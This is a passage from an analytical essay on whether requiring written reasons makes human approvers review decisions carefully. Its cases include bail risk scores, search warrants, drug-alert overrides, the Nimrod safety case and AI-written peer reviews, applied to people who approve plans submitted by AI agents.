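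The tool's designers intended it to advise clerks, but at that override rate it was in effect making the decisions. In an article for HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, Niklas concludes that how automated a system is in practice depends less on its designers' assumptions than on how people use it.

Poland no longer uses the tool; Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zielenska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* gives 2019 as its last year. In 2018 the country's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament should have specified the data used for profiling in a statute instead of leaving this to a ministerial regulation. The ruling concerned legal authority, so it did not settle whether clerks could have been an effective check if disagreeing with the tool had been easier.

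### Bail decisions in Kentucky

A Kentucky law that took effect in June 2011 used the same device, with a very different result. It required judges deciding on bail to consider a score that predicted whether the defendant would miss court or commit another crime. For defendants scored as low or moderate risk, the default was release without any payment up front, and a judge who wanted to demand money had to give a reason.

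Megan Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, tracked the law's effects using records from more than a million criminal cases. The law changed the kind of bail that judges set but only slightly increased the number of people released before trial, and these changes wore off as judges returned to their old habits. The default covered the great majority of defendants, but judges set it aside more often than not. Missed court dates and crimes by people awaiting trial rose somewhat.

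Polish clerks almost never departed from the machine's recommendation, while Kentucky judges routinely did, although both had to give a reason when they departed. The model offers a possible explanation. A judge who releases someone who then commits a serious crime may face bad press and an election, so *L* is very large, and having to write a few words about flight risk hardly moves the threshold. A clerk has less at stake in any one case, less time and a supervisor to worry about, so even the small effort of writing a reason can have a large effect. The comparison is loose because the two systems differ in nearly every other way. The Kentucky law also introduced the mandatory score, the default and the reason requirement together, so the data can't show the effect of requiring reasons.

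*If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Alex Albright, 2019) examines which defendants lost the benefit of the default. The gap between black and white defendants in initial bail decisions grew after the law, partly because judges in different places responded to it differently. But judges were also more likely to override the default for a black defendant than for a white one with a similar, moderate risk score. Stevenson found no effect on racial gaps in who stayed in jail, after allowing for regional trends. Both findings can be true because they concern different stages of a case.

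Albright's result weakens the claim that requiring a reason restrains biased overrides, because judges had to give a reason and still used their discretion unequally. A stricter requirement might have done more, since judges could meet this one in a few words.

Kentucky replaced its original score with the Public Safety Assessment in 2013. Albright's later paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compares similar defendants with and without a lenient recommendation and finds that the recommendation itself made judges considerably more lenient. She suggests that it protected them from blame if a release went badly. In the model, a recommendation to release lowers *L* for anyone who follows it, which moves the threshold in the same direction as a tax on disagreement.

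### Search warrants in Utah

Utah's warrant process involves no machine recommendation, but its judges approve other people's plans. A police officer who wants to search a home or a phone must explain in writing why there is good reason to expect evidence there. A judge then grants the request or sends it back, and does not have to write reasons for granting it.

In *Unwarranted Warrants?* (2025), Miguel de Figueiredo, Brett Hashimoto and Dane Thorley analysed more than 33,000 reviews from the state's electronic warrant system, which logs when a judge opens a request and when they decide. Judges approved about 93% of requests on first submission and 98% eventually. The median review took three minutes, and judges approved one request in ten within 60 seconds of opening it.

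At a normal reading speed of about 250 words a minute, a judge can read half a printed page in one minute. A judge probably could not examine the grounds for searching a home in that time, unless the request was very short or the judge already knew the case. The approval rate is weaker evidence of shallow review, because officers who know that a judge will read their requests may submit only strong ones. If only 2% of requests were bad, a judge who caught every one would still approve 98%.

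Judges approved 93% of requests at first and 98% in the end, so they later approved about 50 of every 70 they had not approved at first. Most refusals therefore only delayed the officer, which should make *D* small. Judges still seldom refused, perhaps because they thought nearly all the requests were sound, or because they found approving easier than explaining to an officer what was missing.

In the study, every request approved within a minute came with an officer's written explanation, so a proposer's reasons are no evidence that the approver examined them. The study doesn't show that requiring judges to write reasons would change how they review requests, because it has no comparison with judges who had to write them.

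### The case for asking only those who disagree

If a tool is usually right and the people using it often overrule it wrongly, requiring written reasons for overruling it can reduce errors. Suppose a tool gets five recommendations in a hundred wrong, and an official overrules ten, of which three were wrong and seven were right. That leaves nine errors, two that the official missed and seven that the official created. If having to write reasons makes the official give up half of these overrides at random, errors fall to seven on average. If the official gives up all ten, errors fall to five. If the official mostly drops the weak ones, as the New York police officers seem to have done with their stops, errors could fall below five.

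The argument reverses if most of the official's overrides are right. If an official overrules five recommendations, is right about four, and ends up with two errors in all, dropping half of those overrides at random raises the average number of errors to 3.5. So the case for one-sided reasons depends on whether more than half of the overrides are mistakes for the particular tool and its users. If some errors are much worse than others, it depends instead on whether the overrides do more harm than good.

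Supporters of requiring reasons only for disagreement with a tool can also appeal to consistency. According to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, the Polish government presented its tool as a way to standardise assessments and the allocation of help across the country. Albright's findings suggest that overrides can introduce unequal treatment, and a written reason at least gives someone a place to look for it. This requirement also produces less text. Where officials agree with a tool 98% of the time, they write a fiftieth as much as they would if every decision needed a reason, and a reader might get through it all.

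### The case against

By the same arithmetic, an organisation that asks for reasons only when officials disagree with the tool can't tell from those reasons whether overrides are mostly mistakes. It has to examine a sample of cases in which officials agreed as well as cases in which they didn't. If the tool starts making a new kind of error and officials accept it every time, there will be no override reasons to reveal it, and the tool will appear to work well. Overrides are also one of the few ways the people running a tool learn where it fails, so a rule that makes overrides rarer delays repairs.

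Requiring reasons only for refusals also divides the blame unevenly. An official who rejects a sound recommendation leaves a signed explanation of the mistake, while one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the machine. Even if writing reasons took no time, an official who thinks about how each file would read after a disaster would have a reason to agree. Doctors who override drug-safety warnings are similarly asked for reasons and often give a stock phrase, so the rule may not produce a useful record of the disagreement.

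The direction of the recommendation also matters. In Kentucky, the default for most defendants was release, so the judge had to give a reason for the harsher choice. An IPIC recommendation may favour enforcement, in which case the official has to give a reason for not enforcing. Anyone who argues that officials should have to justify disagreeing with a recommendation therefore has to specify which mistake the organisation is more worried about.

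Requiring reasons for both choices avoids tilting approvers toward one of them, but it takes time. An approver who handles 20 plans a day and spends four minutes writing about each uses 80 minutes, much of which may come out of the time for reading. Approvers who find both choices laborious can also leave the request in the queue or pass it to a colleague, and the model includes neither option. A company could limit the time spent writing by requiring full reasons, for either choice, only when a plan has a step that nobody can undo. For the rest, it could read a random sample of approvals and refusals without requiring reasons in advance. The company could also use the sample to learn whether its approvers' refusals are mostly mistakes, which it needs to know before it makes refusing more work.

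## How written reasons become boilerplate and when readers can stop it

Most systems that require written reasons probably drift towards boilerplate, so an organisation's approval notes may look much better in the first month than a year later.

### How the notes decline

Suppose the company requires approvers to write a reason for every plan its AI agents submit. In the first week, an approver receives four requests a day and writes a few sentences about each. Then the agents get more work, and the approver receives 40 requests a day. At five minutes each, the notes alone would take more than three hours. The approvers complain, so the company adds a menu of reasons such as "Low risk" and "Backup confirmed", with a text box for anything else.

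Choosing a reason from a menu saves time, but approvers no longer have to put their reasons into words, and some would have noticed while writing that they had none. Someone who never looked at the backup can choose "Backup confirmed" as quickly as someone who did. The few who still use the text box mostly paste what they wrote the day before. The entries become so alike that the person who used to read them learns nothing from them and stops. The approvers notice that nobody asks about their notes and put even less effort into them.

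Written reasons can become boilerplate even when everyone behaves sensibly. The decline starts when approvers have many requests to handle, and it is hard to reverse when nobody reads the reasons, because an approver who goes back to writing careful notes gets nothing for it.

### What doctors enter when they override a drug alert

When a doctor orders a medicine, hospital software can warn that the drug interacts badly with another, that the patient is allergic to it, or that the dose looks wrong. The doctor can usually cancel the order, change it or override the alert, and many systems prompt the doctor for a reason for an override.

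*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) counted 4.45 million alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh between June 2015 and December 2017. Doctors overrode 95.2% of them. For inpatients, the software produced more than three alerts for every medicine ordered. A single prescription for 9 mg of warfarin, made up of tablets of different strengths, could set off several duplicate-drug alerts.

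Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied 496 overrides in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied 6,551 at a hospital in Medina. All three systems offered a menu and a text box.

| | Riyadh, 2015–2017 | Harvard-affiliated practices, 2009–2011 | Medina, 2020 |
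|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides studied | 4,231,743 | 496 | 6,551 |
| Most common reason | "Physician approved override", 43.3% | "Will monitor as recommended", 43.9% | "Will monitor as recommended", 33% |
| No reason given | 37.7% | 16.1% | 13.0% |
| Reason typed in the doctor's own words | 0.3% | 3.6% | 0.7% |

"Physician approved override" means only that a physician clicked "override". The Riyadh menu included the option "No overridden reason selected". Of the 13,461 typed entries there, 68% were meaningless characters such as "CCCC" and "Gjgfh", which leaves about one intelligible typed reason per thousand overrides. The pattern extends beyond these hospitals. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies with average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. The most common reasons were that the doctor would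 monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the medicine before.

A stock reason doesn't show that the decision was wrong. In Riyadh, two assessors judged 244 of 307 sampled overrides (79%) appropriate. Duplicate-drug alerts made up four fifths of the total, but the sample included similar numbers of most alert types. Weighting each type by how often it occurred raises the figure to about 87%, though that estimate depends mainly on 37 duplicate-drug alerts. The doctors were usually right, so they had little reason to write anything. But they were right in only 16 of 37 sampled overrides of alerts about newly recorded allergies, where they chose reasons from the same menu.

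Slight and colleagues compared prescribers' reasons for overriding alerts with the patients' charts. They judged 158 of the 496 overrides (32%) inappropriate because the drugs put patients at risk of, for example, a sharp fall in blood pressure. The sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, so the results don't describe the average doctor. In 121 otherwise appropriate overrides, the prescriber had promised to monitor the patient, but the charts showed the monitoring in only 43. Some patients in the other 78 cases may have had their tests elsewhere, but probably not most.

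In 80 cases, prescribers chose "Other" and left the text box empty, but in 70 of these the chart contained a plausible reason for the override. Anyone who judged these doctors by their entries alone would have ranked them inaccurately, because the more respectable-looking entries often described something that never happened and the blank ones often concealed a sound decision.

### Why the antibiotic prompt did better

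Like the drug alerts, the prompt for unnecessary antibiotics interrupted clinicians and asked them for a reason, yet it reduced prescribing. The comparison is loose because the antibiotic researchers measured prescriptions against a control group, while the drug-alert researchers mostly counted what doctors entered. Doctors in Riyadh did accept about 215,000 alerts, some of which may have prevented harm. Still, the two systems differed in ways that probably matter.

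The antibiotic prompt appeared only when clinicians ordered an antibiotic for a short list of diagnoses, so it interrupted them far less often than the Riyadh alerts did. It was also usually right. Most of the Riyadh alerts flagged orders that were fine, so doctors learned that they could safely dismiss an alert unread. The antibiotic prompt had no menu, so clinicians could not simply click "Physician approved override."

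Colleagues could also read the antibiotic reasons in the patient's record, while Alsaidan et al. describe no comparable audience for the Riyadh entries. No trial has varied these features one at a time, so nobody knows which matters most. Relevance alone doesn't seem to be enough, since the hospitals that Slight et al. studied had already cut their list of alerts to reduce false alarms, and prescribers there still overrode 60% of the remaining alerts.

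### The Nimrod safety case

Long documents can become boilerplate too. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan after fuel reached a very hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated why the safety case had not prevented the accident.

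The manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew up the first two phases of the safety case, and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up the third. Another company, QinetiQ, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

The review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how the approval went. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the fire hazard from the hot pipe. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that the work was finished and, the review concluded, deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed the work off without reading any of them.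 The ministry's team later rated the fire hazard "tolerable". In his 2017 speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave recalled that the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon".

The errors were plain ones. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* lists several:

- The safety case claimed that the part of the aircraft where the fire started had fire detection and suppression. It had neither.
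- It claimed that the hot pipe was in use only while the engines started. Crews used it throughout the flight.
- It put leaks from fuel couplings at one in a million flying hours. By 2006 the aircraft in operation had about one a fortnight.

People who flew or repaired the aircraft could have corrected all three. But the engineers and crews at the Nimrod's home base had no part in writing the safety case, and few knew it existed. According to the manual, the full safety case could be opened from only one computer terminal, on a BAE Systems site.

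Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a shared assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The people writing the safety case therefore had only to supply text supporting a conclusion they had already accepted. This resembled the defensive thinking of people who record their position before writing down their thoughts, but it involved three organisations over several years. The safety case was also full of detail about the Nimrod, so specific wording does not guarantee that anyone has examined the matter.

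Haddon-Cave recommended that the armed services write safety cases themselves instead of contracting them out, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He wanted the documents to be short, easy to understand and in proportion to the risk, and to be renamed "risk cases" so that authors would look for dangers instead of assuming safety. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), but rejected the new name.

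He still called safety cases invaluable in 2017 and did not want to abolish them. Wilkinson, replying to a critic of safety cases, argues that producing them was neither cheap nor easy and made companies take much more responsibility. Neither view has much data behind it. Sujan (2016) cites studies that found little evidence on whether safety cases work as a tool for regulators. The Nimrod is a single case, and an investigation that starts from a disaster can't show how many other disasters safety cases prevented.

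### When careful review pays

An approver who expects nobody to read the reasons has little to gain from writing real ones. Suppose a careful review with an honest reason takes 20 minutes, and a stock reason without a review takes 2. Being found out costs the approver the equivalent of 240 minutes, perhaps because they have to redo a morning's approvals with a specialist. Let *q* be the chance that somebody reads a given entry, and *r* the chance that a reader recognises a stock reason as one. Care then costs 20 minutes, and a stock reason costs 2 + 240*qr* on average. Care is cheaper if

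*qr* > (20 − 2) / 240 = 7.5%

| Stock reasons that readers recognise | Entries they must read |
|---|---|
| 90% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 15% |
| 25% | 30% |
| 10% | 75% |
| 5% | More than all of them |

Helping readers recognise stock reasons can therefore be more useful than having them read a larger share of the reasons. If readers recognise fewer than 7.5% of the stock reasons they read, even reading every reason would not make taking care worthwhile.

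A menu brings *r* close to zero, because approvers leave the same entry whether or not they examined the plan. In Riyadh, doctors overrode about 4,500 alerts a day. Reading 15% of these entries at a minute each would have taken eleven hours a day, and the reader would have learned almost nothing about which doctors had thought about the alert.

If a reader also mistakes a share *f* of honest reasons for stock ones, careful approvers sometimes face the penalty too, and the condition becomes *q*(*r* − *f*) > 7.5%. A reader who recognises half the stock reasons but mistakes a fifth of the honest ones for stock has to read more than 25% of entries, instead of more than 15%. A reader who can't tell stock reasons from honest ones gives approvers no incentive to take care, however severe the penalty.

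The calculation assumes a separate penalty for each stock reason. An approver who handles 20 plans in a day and approves them all with stock reasons saves 360 minutes. If the company treats all the stock reasons it finds that day as one offence, the penalty is at most 240 minutes, so even certain discovery would not deter the approver. Increasing the penalty with each stock reason found could help, for example by having the approver review again every plan approved with one.

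The condition also leaves out approvers who care about the plans themselves, and who need less watching. The others are influenced by how likely they think it is that someone will read their entries. They will judge this mostly by whether anyone has ever asked about their entries, so a reader who never replies has little effect.

If a reading takes *t* minutes and reveals a share *r* of the stock reasons, the reader spends 0.075 × *t*/*r* minutes per approval, so the best reading method is the one with the lowest *t*/*r*. Suppose that skimming an entry takes one minute and reveals a tenth of the stock reasons, while opening the plan and comparing takes four minutes and reveals half. Skimming then takes 0.75 minutes per approval and comparing takes 0.6. For 20 approvers with 20 plans each, skimming takes five hours a day and comparing takes four. The reader who opens the plans will also find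 some bad ones.

These numbers are invented, and a reader who doesn't understand databases could spend four minutes on the plan without learning much. According to the Military Aviation Authority's manual, organisations widely recognise that writing a safety case takes skill but often overlook the skill needed to challenge one.

### Reasons as a costly signal

A reader without that skill may still learn something from a written reason. American judges face this problem when they review regulations on subjects, such as lead exposure, that the agency knows far more about than they do. In *hard look review*, the court examines the quality of the agency's explanation instead of deciding whether the regulation is good. Critics object that a judge who can't assess the regulation can't assess the explanation either.

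Stephenson (2006), in *A Costly Signaling Theory of Hard Look Review*, answers that the explanation can be useful even if the judge can't follow it. Good explanations take a lot of resources to produce, so an agency that produces one must think the regulation is worth them. If the agency and the court tend to value the same things, the court can treat the agency's use of those resources as evidence in the regulation's favour. Stephenson compares this with the theory that companies advertise partly to show that they can afford to, because they expect customers to come back.

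Suppose an approver handles plans worth anywhere from 0 to 60 minutes of their time, spread evenly, so the average plan is worth 30. If a thorough explanation takes 20 minutes, the approver writes one only for plans worth more than 20, and these are worth 40 on average. A reader who sees a thorough explanation can therefore raise their estimate of the plan's worth from 30 minutes to 40, even without understanding the explanation.

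The argument works only if the approver and the reader want roughly the same things, and if the polish, detail and length of the explanation reflect the effort that went into writing it. Stephenson doesn't claim that signalling is the only purpose of requiring explanations, or even the main one.

The effort an approver puts into written reasons is a weaker signal than it looks, because it shows how much they want the plan to go ahead, which may have nothing to do with whether they examined it. An approver whose manager insists on having the merge tonight might willingly spend 20 minutes defending it. The length of a document is also weak evidence of its author's beliefs when somebody else pays for it. The Nimrod safety case was expensive, but the ministry paid for it and BAE Systems earned money by producing it. Haddon-Cave says that authors often made such documents long to justify the invoice.

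### When a language model writes the reasons

Language models make explanations much faster to write. If the explanation in the example takes one minute instead of 20, the approver writes one for every plan worth more than a minute. The explained plans are worth 30.5 minutes on average, against 30 for all plans, so a reader now learns almost nothing about a plan's value from seeing a thorough explanation.

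The best evidence that written reasons become boilerplate comes from job applications. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied Freelancer.com, where employers post jobs and freelancers apply in writing. An employer may receive around 60 applications within minutes, according to the Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, and so has to judge quickly. Galdin and Silbert found that before language models, employers would pay considerably more for workers whose applications closely fitted the job, but afterwards they would not. In their simulated market where written applications carry no information, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Those two figures depend on the model being right.

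*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same site's introduction of a tool that writes cover letters. Freelancers with access to it sent letters that fitted the jobs better, and they heard back from employers more often. Weaker writers improved most. Only a minority of applications used the tool, yet the correlation between a well-fitted letter and a reply fell by about half across the site. Employers relied more on other information, such as reviews from past clients.

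*Labor market signals* (2026) reports that language models improved cover letters, but mostly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters, so the improvements did not lead to more interviews. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models put more value on good letters that people had written themselves. A dozen hiring managers, recruiters and lawyers told LeadDev, a trade publication, that cover letters had become so similar that they were virtually meaningless. One manager rarely reads them unless the CV already stands out. The company's approval notes lost their reader in the same way.

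These effects may differ in size for approval notes, because a cover letter promotes its author while an approval note defends a decision. The mechanism should still apply, since both kinds of reader infer effort from text. An approver could paste the merge plan into a language model, ask why it is safe, and receive the answer "Step 1 backs up both databases before any change, and the restore test at step 5 limits the risk of data loss." This note is specific to the plan and cites the right steps, but it misses the flaw. Another model might notice the flaw and alert the approver, but the reader still couldn't tell from the note whether a person had examined the plan.

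This also removes the extra incentive that a well-chosen question can give approvers to check the plan. In the earlier example, stating what protects the company if the irreversible step fails took one minute after a check and eight without one, so a check was worthwhile if it took up to about 8.6 minutes. Suppose a language model cuts the time for a made-up answer to one minute. Approving without a check then loses 8.6 minutes on average, 7.6 from the risk that the plan is bad and one for writing the answer, which is less than the 9.6 lost by refusing. An approver who checks writes the one-minute answer only if the plan is good. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if it takes less than about 7.6 minutes, the same limit as when no reasons are required.

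Peer review is closer to approval than job applications are, because reviewers give written reasons for recommending that a paper be accepted or rejected. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang et al., 2024) estimated that language models had written or substantially altered between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text of reviews for several AI conferences. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline and among reviewers who were less likely to reply to authors afterwards. In November 2025 Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and so has an interest in the result, estimated that language models had written about a fifth of the roughly 75,800 reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. Nobody can check each case, but even half that share would be about 7,500 reviews.

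Language models can also prompt reviewers to write more specific reasons. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised experiment with more than 20,000 reviews for the ICLR conference. A model read some reviewers' drafts and pointed out comments that were vague or that the submitted paper already answered. About 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews, and independent readers generally preferred the revised versions. A company could use a model to send back "Reviewed, looks fine" with a question about step 4, provided that a model does not also write the answer.

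### Ways to recognise boilerplate

Readers who want to raise *r* can look at the text, at how the approver behaved, or at whether the approver can stop a bad plan.

| Method | What it can reveal | How an approver could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare entries with each other | Copied or stock wording | Have a language model reword each entry |
| Check specific facts | Claims that are false | State only facts copied from the plan |
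| Measure time spent | Approvals too fast for reading | Leave the plan open on the screen |
| Ask follow-up questions | Whether the approver understands the plan | Read the plan after receiving the question |
| Plant bad plans | Whether the approver stops them | Learn what the planted plans look like |

The easiest way to find boilerplate is to compare entries. One simple measure is the number of distinct words two entries share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. "Reviewed, backup in place, low risk" and "Reviewed, backup in place, approved" share four words out of seven, or 57%. "Step 4 deletes before step 5 tests" shares none with either. A computer can compare thousands of entries this way and show the reader the most repetitive ones. But two honest notes about similar merges will also look alike, and two AI-written notes may share few words and be equally empty. The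 Military Aviation Authority's manual treats similarity as a reason to look more closely when all the safety cases in a field start to look the same.

It may be more useful to compare an entry with the text the approver had on screen. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, had 47 people write about a short story, with an AI suggestion beside at least one of their two tasks. People who saw a fully written AI answer produced text that was closer to it in wording and sentiment. An approver's note that closely follows the agent's summary of its plan is therefore weak evidence that the approver looked any further. Outside help was also hard to prevent in the experiment. The researchers told participants not to use other AI tools, but seven of the original 54 did and had to be excluded.

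Specific facts help only if someone checks them. The claim that the Nimrod had fire suppression in the affected zone was specific, but inspecting the aircraft would have shown it was false. The facts should also come from outside the plan. An approver, or a language model, can copy "backup at step 1" from the plan, but has to open the backup log to report when somebody last restored the customer database and how long that took.

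Slight and colleagues' comparison with the charts suggests how an organisation could make the menu of reasons more useful. A doctor who chooses "Will monitor as recommended" gives a boilerplate explanation but also makes a promise with a deadline. The study's criteria allowed two weeks for a test after an alert about digoxin, a heart drug, and three weeks for a test of warfarin's effect on the blood. Software could look for the test at the deadline and remind the doctor if it is missing. An approver who chooses "Restore test will run before deletion" makes a similar promise, and a program could block step 4 until the test has succeeded.

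Review time is useful mainly as evidence that an approver didn't read carefully. The Utah judges who approved search warrants within a minute of opening them probably didn't read much, but a plan may stay open for half an hour only because the approver is away.

Follow-up questions work differently because the approver doesn't know the question in advance. An hour after approving the merge, an approver might have to answer "What would we have left if the backup turned out to be unreadable?" Someone who examined the plan can answer in a sentence, while someone who didn't has to read it first. A language model can also help an approver who hasn't examined the plan answer the question, so a short conversation is probably better than a message. The Liang study offers indirect support, since reviewers whose text showed more signs of AI use also engaged less when authors replied to them.

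Planting known errors lets an organisation check what reviewers catch without having to judge how thorough their written reasons sound. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that the *British Medical Journal* was about to publish, inserted eight weaknesses in its design, analysis or interpretation, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. About 16% found none, and only a tenth found four or more. An editor without the list of planted errors would have had trouble telling which reviews had missed the most.

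A company can also use planted cases to measure *r*. It could mix entries it knows to be careful with entries somebody wrote in two minutes without opening the plan, then count how many of each kind the reader flags as careless. These counts would give the figures for the reading calculation, including the share of careful approvers the reader wrongly accuses.

### What changes when reviewers sign their reviews

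Approvers might take more care if colleagues can see who wrote each reason, even when the official reader has no time to read them. Medical journals have tested this by asking reviewers to sign their reviews. Godlee and colleagues asked some reviewers to sign, and signing made no difference to how many of the eight errors they found.

Van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues (1999) randomly assigned reviewers of 125 papers submitted to the *British Medical Journal* either to have their names revealed to the authors or to stay anonymous. Editors and authors rated the reviews on a scale from 1 to 5, and named reviewers averaged 3.09 while anonymous ones averaged 3.06. Reviewers who were asked to be identified declined to review more often (35%) than the others (23%).

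In a later trial at the same journal, van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010) told some reviewers that their signed reviews might appear online. These reviewers spent about 25 minutes longer on average, but their reviews were no better. By the reading calculation, that is a poor use of time for an approver with 20 plans to get through. Both groups expected to sign, so the trial tested only the effect of the wider audience.

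Walsh, Rooney and colleagues (2000) found more benefit at the *British Journal of Psychiatry*. Signed reviews were somewhat better and more courteous, and they took longer to write. But reviewers who signed were more likely to recommend publication, perhaps because they were reluctant to criticise an author who would know their name and might one day review their work.

An approver who works alongside the person proposing a plan has even more reason to be lenient. If the company wants approvers to sign their reasons, it would probably do better to show those reasons to a specialist who will ask questions than to the colleague waiting for approval.

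## Accountability when the advice comes from a machine

The Polish job-centre tool and Kentucky's risk scores both gave recommendations to people who then had to decide. A machine's recommendation changes how accountability works. The person who has to explain the decision may look harder for mistakes, or may simply answer that the machine recommended it.

### Acting on bad advice and missing what nobody flagged

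Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A *commission error* is acting on a machine's wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Suppose the company installs a tool that scans every plan before the approver sees it. The approver makes a commission error if the tool marks the database merge "Low risk, approve" and they approve it, even though the six steps show the flaw. They make an omission error if the tool lists two minor warnings and they deal with both but never look at the order of steps 4 and 5.

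Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, measured both errors in a simulated flight. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They pressed a button when a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marker. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

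| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed, out of 6 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | None given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved performance overall, but students who had it handled fewer than half of the 12 events on which it failed. Only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all of them. On average, the students thought the aid gave correct instructions 82% of the time, when it actually did so 94% of the time, so excessive trust doesn't explain these errors.

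Three further studies in the report suggest an explanation. Participants read scenarios about an aircraft, a car or a nuclear reactor in which a computer and the ordinary gauges disagreed. With both sources on the page, people showed no general preference for the computer and tended to follow the more reliable source. Skitka concludes that people make commission errors mainly because they don't look at the other evidence, and not because they look at it and dismiss it. The comparison is imperfect, because people reading a scenario have no joystick to attend to. But if people err because they don't look, accountability has a good chance of helping, since a person who expects questions has a reason to look.

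### The machine's advice as an excuse

An approver who expects to be asked "How did you know that the backup would restore?" can open the backup log. With the tool installed, they can also answer "The tool rated it low risk", which is true and takes no work. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, which is mainly about military systems, Cummings warns that decision software can weaken its users' sense of responsibility and so erode accountability. The danger grows when people see the software as an authority, because it then acts as a "moral buffer" between them and their decisions.

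The approver from the earlier model, who gives the merge a 4% chance of being bad, would spend up to 7.6 minutes checking it. If their manager would accept the tool's rating as a partial defence, reducing the approver's loss from a bad plan from 190 minutes to 40, the limit falls to 1.6 minutes and a six-minute check is no longer worthwhile. If the rating also persuades the approver that the chance is only 1%, the limit falls to 0.4 minutes, or 24 seconds. The excuse has this effect even if the approver never uses it, as long as they expect it to work.

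Whether accountability would work depends on the audience. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla argue in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that the benefits of accountability may have limits, because anticipating what a third party prefers can lead to worse decisions. Managers who must report to somebody may consider how much that person values an algorithm's advice. This is again conformity to a known audience, but to its opinion of the machine rather than of the case. For example, an approver whose head of engineering bought the tool can probably guess that agreeing with the tool is the safer answer.

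Relying on the machine can also be right. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction*, a 2022 paper on how people assess their share in what they and a machine do together, notes that when a system is far more capable than its users, they may correctly feel that they contribute little. They may then interfere more than necessary and make the results worse. Outside observers, such as managers, may blame a user for a bad outcome even when trusting the system was reasonable. An approver who expects such blame has a reason to overrule good advice as well as to check bad advice.

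So an experiment that counts only the two errors of automation bias can be misleading. Someone who ignored Skitka's aid completely would follow none of its wrong instructions and miss few of the unannounced events but, judging by the table, would also respond correctly to about 11 fewer of the other 88. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, call the acceptance of wrong advice over-reliance and the rejection of right advice under-reliance. Accountability is worth having only if it reduces over-reliance by more than it increases under-reliance, allowing for how much each mistake matters.

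### Answering for accuracy

The best-known experiment on the question, by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), also used a simulated flight task and made participants accountable for different things. According to the summary by Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) in *Check the box!*, participants who were told beforehand that they would answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias and did more to verify the system's output.

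The result makes sense given what participants were accountable for. Overall performance and accuracy both suffer when the aid is wrong, so people accountable for either have a reason to watch the gauges. A company that holds approvers accountable for how fast plans get through gives them no such reason, even if it calls this accountability. The experiment also met two of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions for useful accountability, because participants knew in advance that they would be held accountable and their audience cared about accuracy.

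*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017) tested 52 undergraduates on a simulated combat task in which they searched a scene and identified friends and enemies, helped by an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students held accountable.

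That is a promising result from a small study, with about 13 students for each combination of aid and accountability if the groups were equal. The aid was also unusually bad. It was right 60% of the time, so someone who checks it finds a mistake in four checks out of ten and soon learns that checking is worthwhile. If a plan-scanning tool lets through one bad plan in 200, an approver who checks all 20 plans it passes each day will find, on average, one mistake every ten working days. A single laboratory session can't test whether accountability would keep them checking through the other 199 plans.

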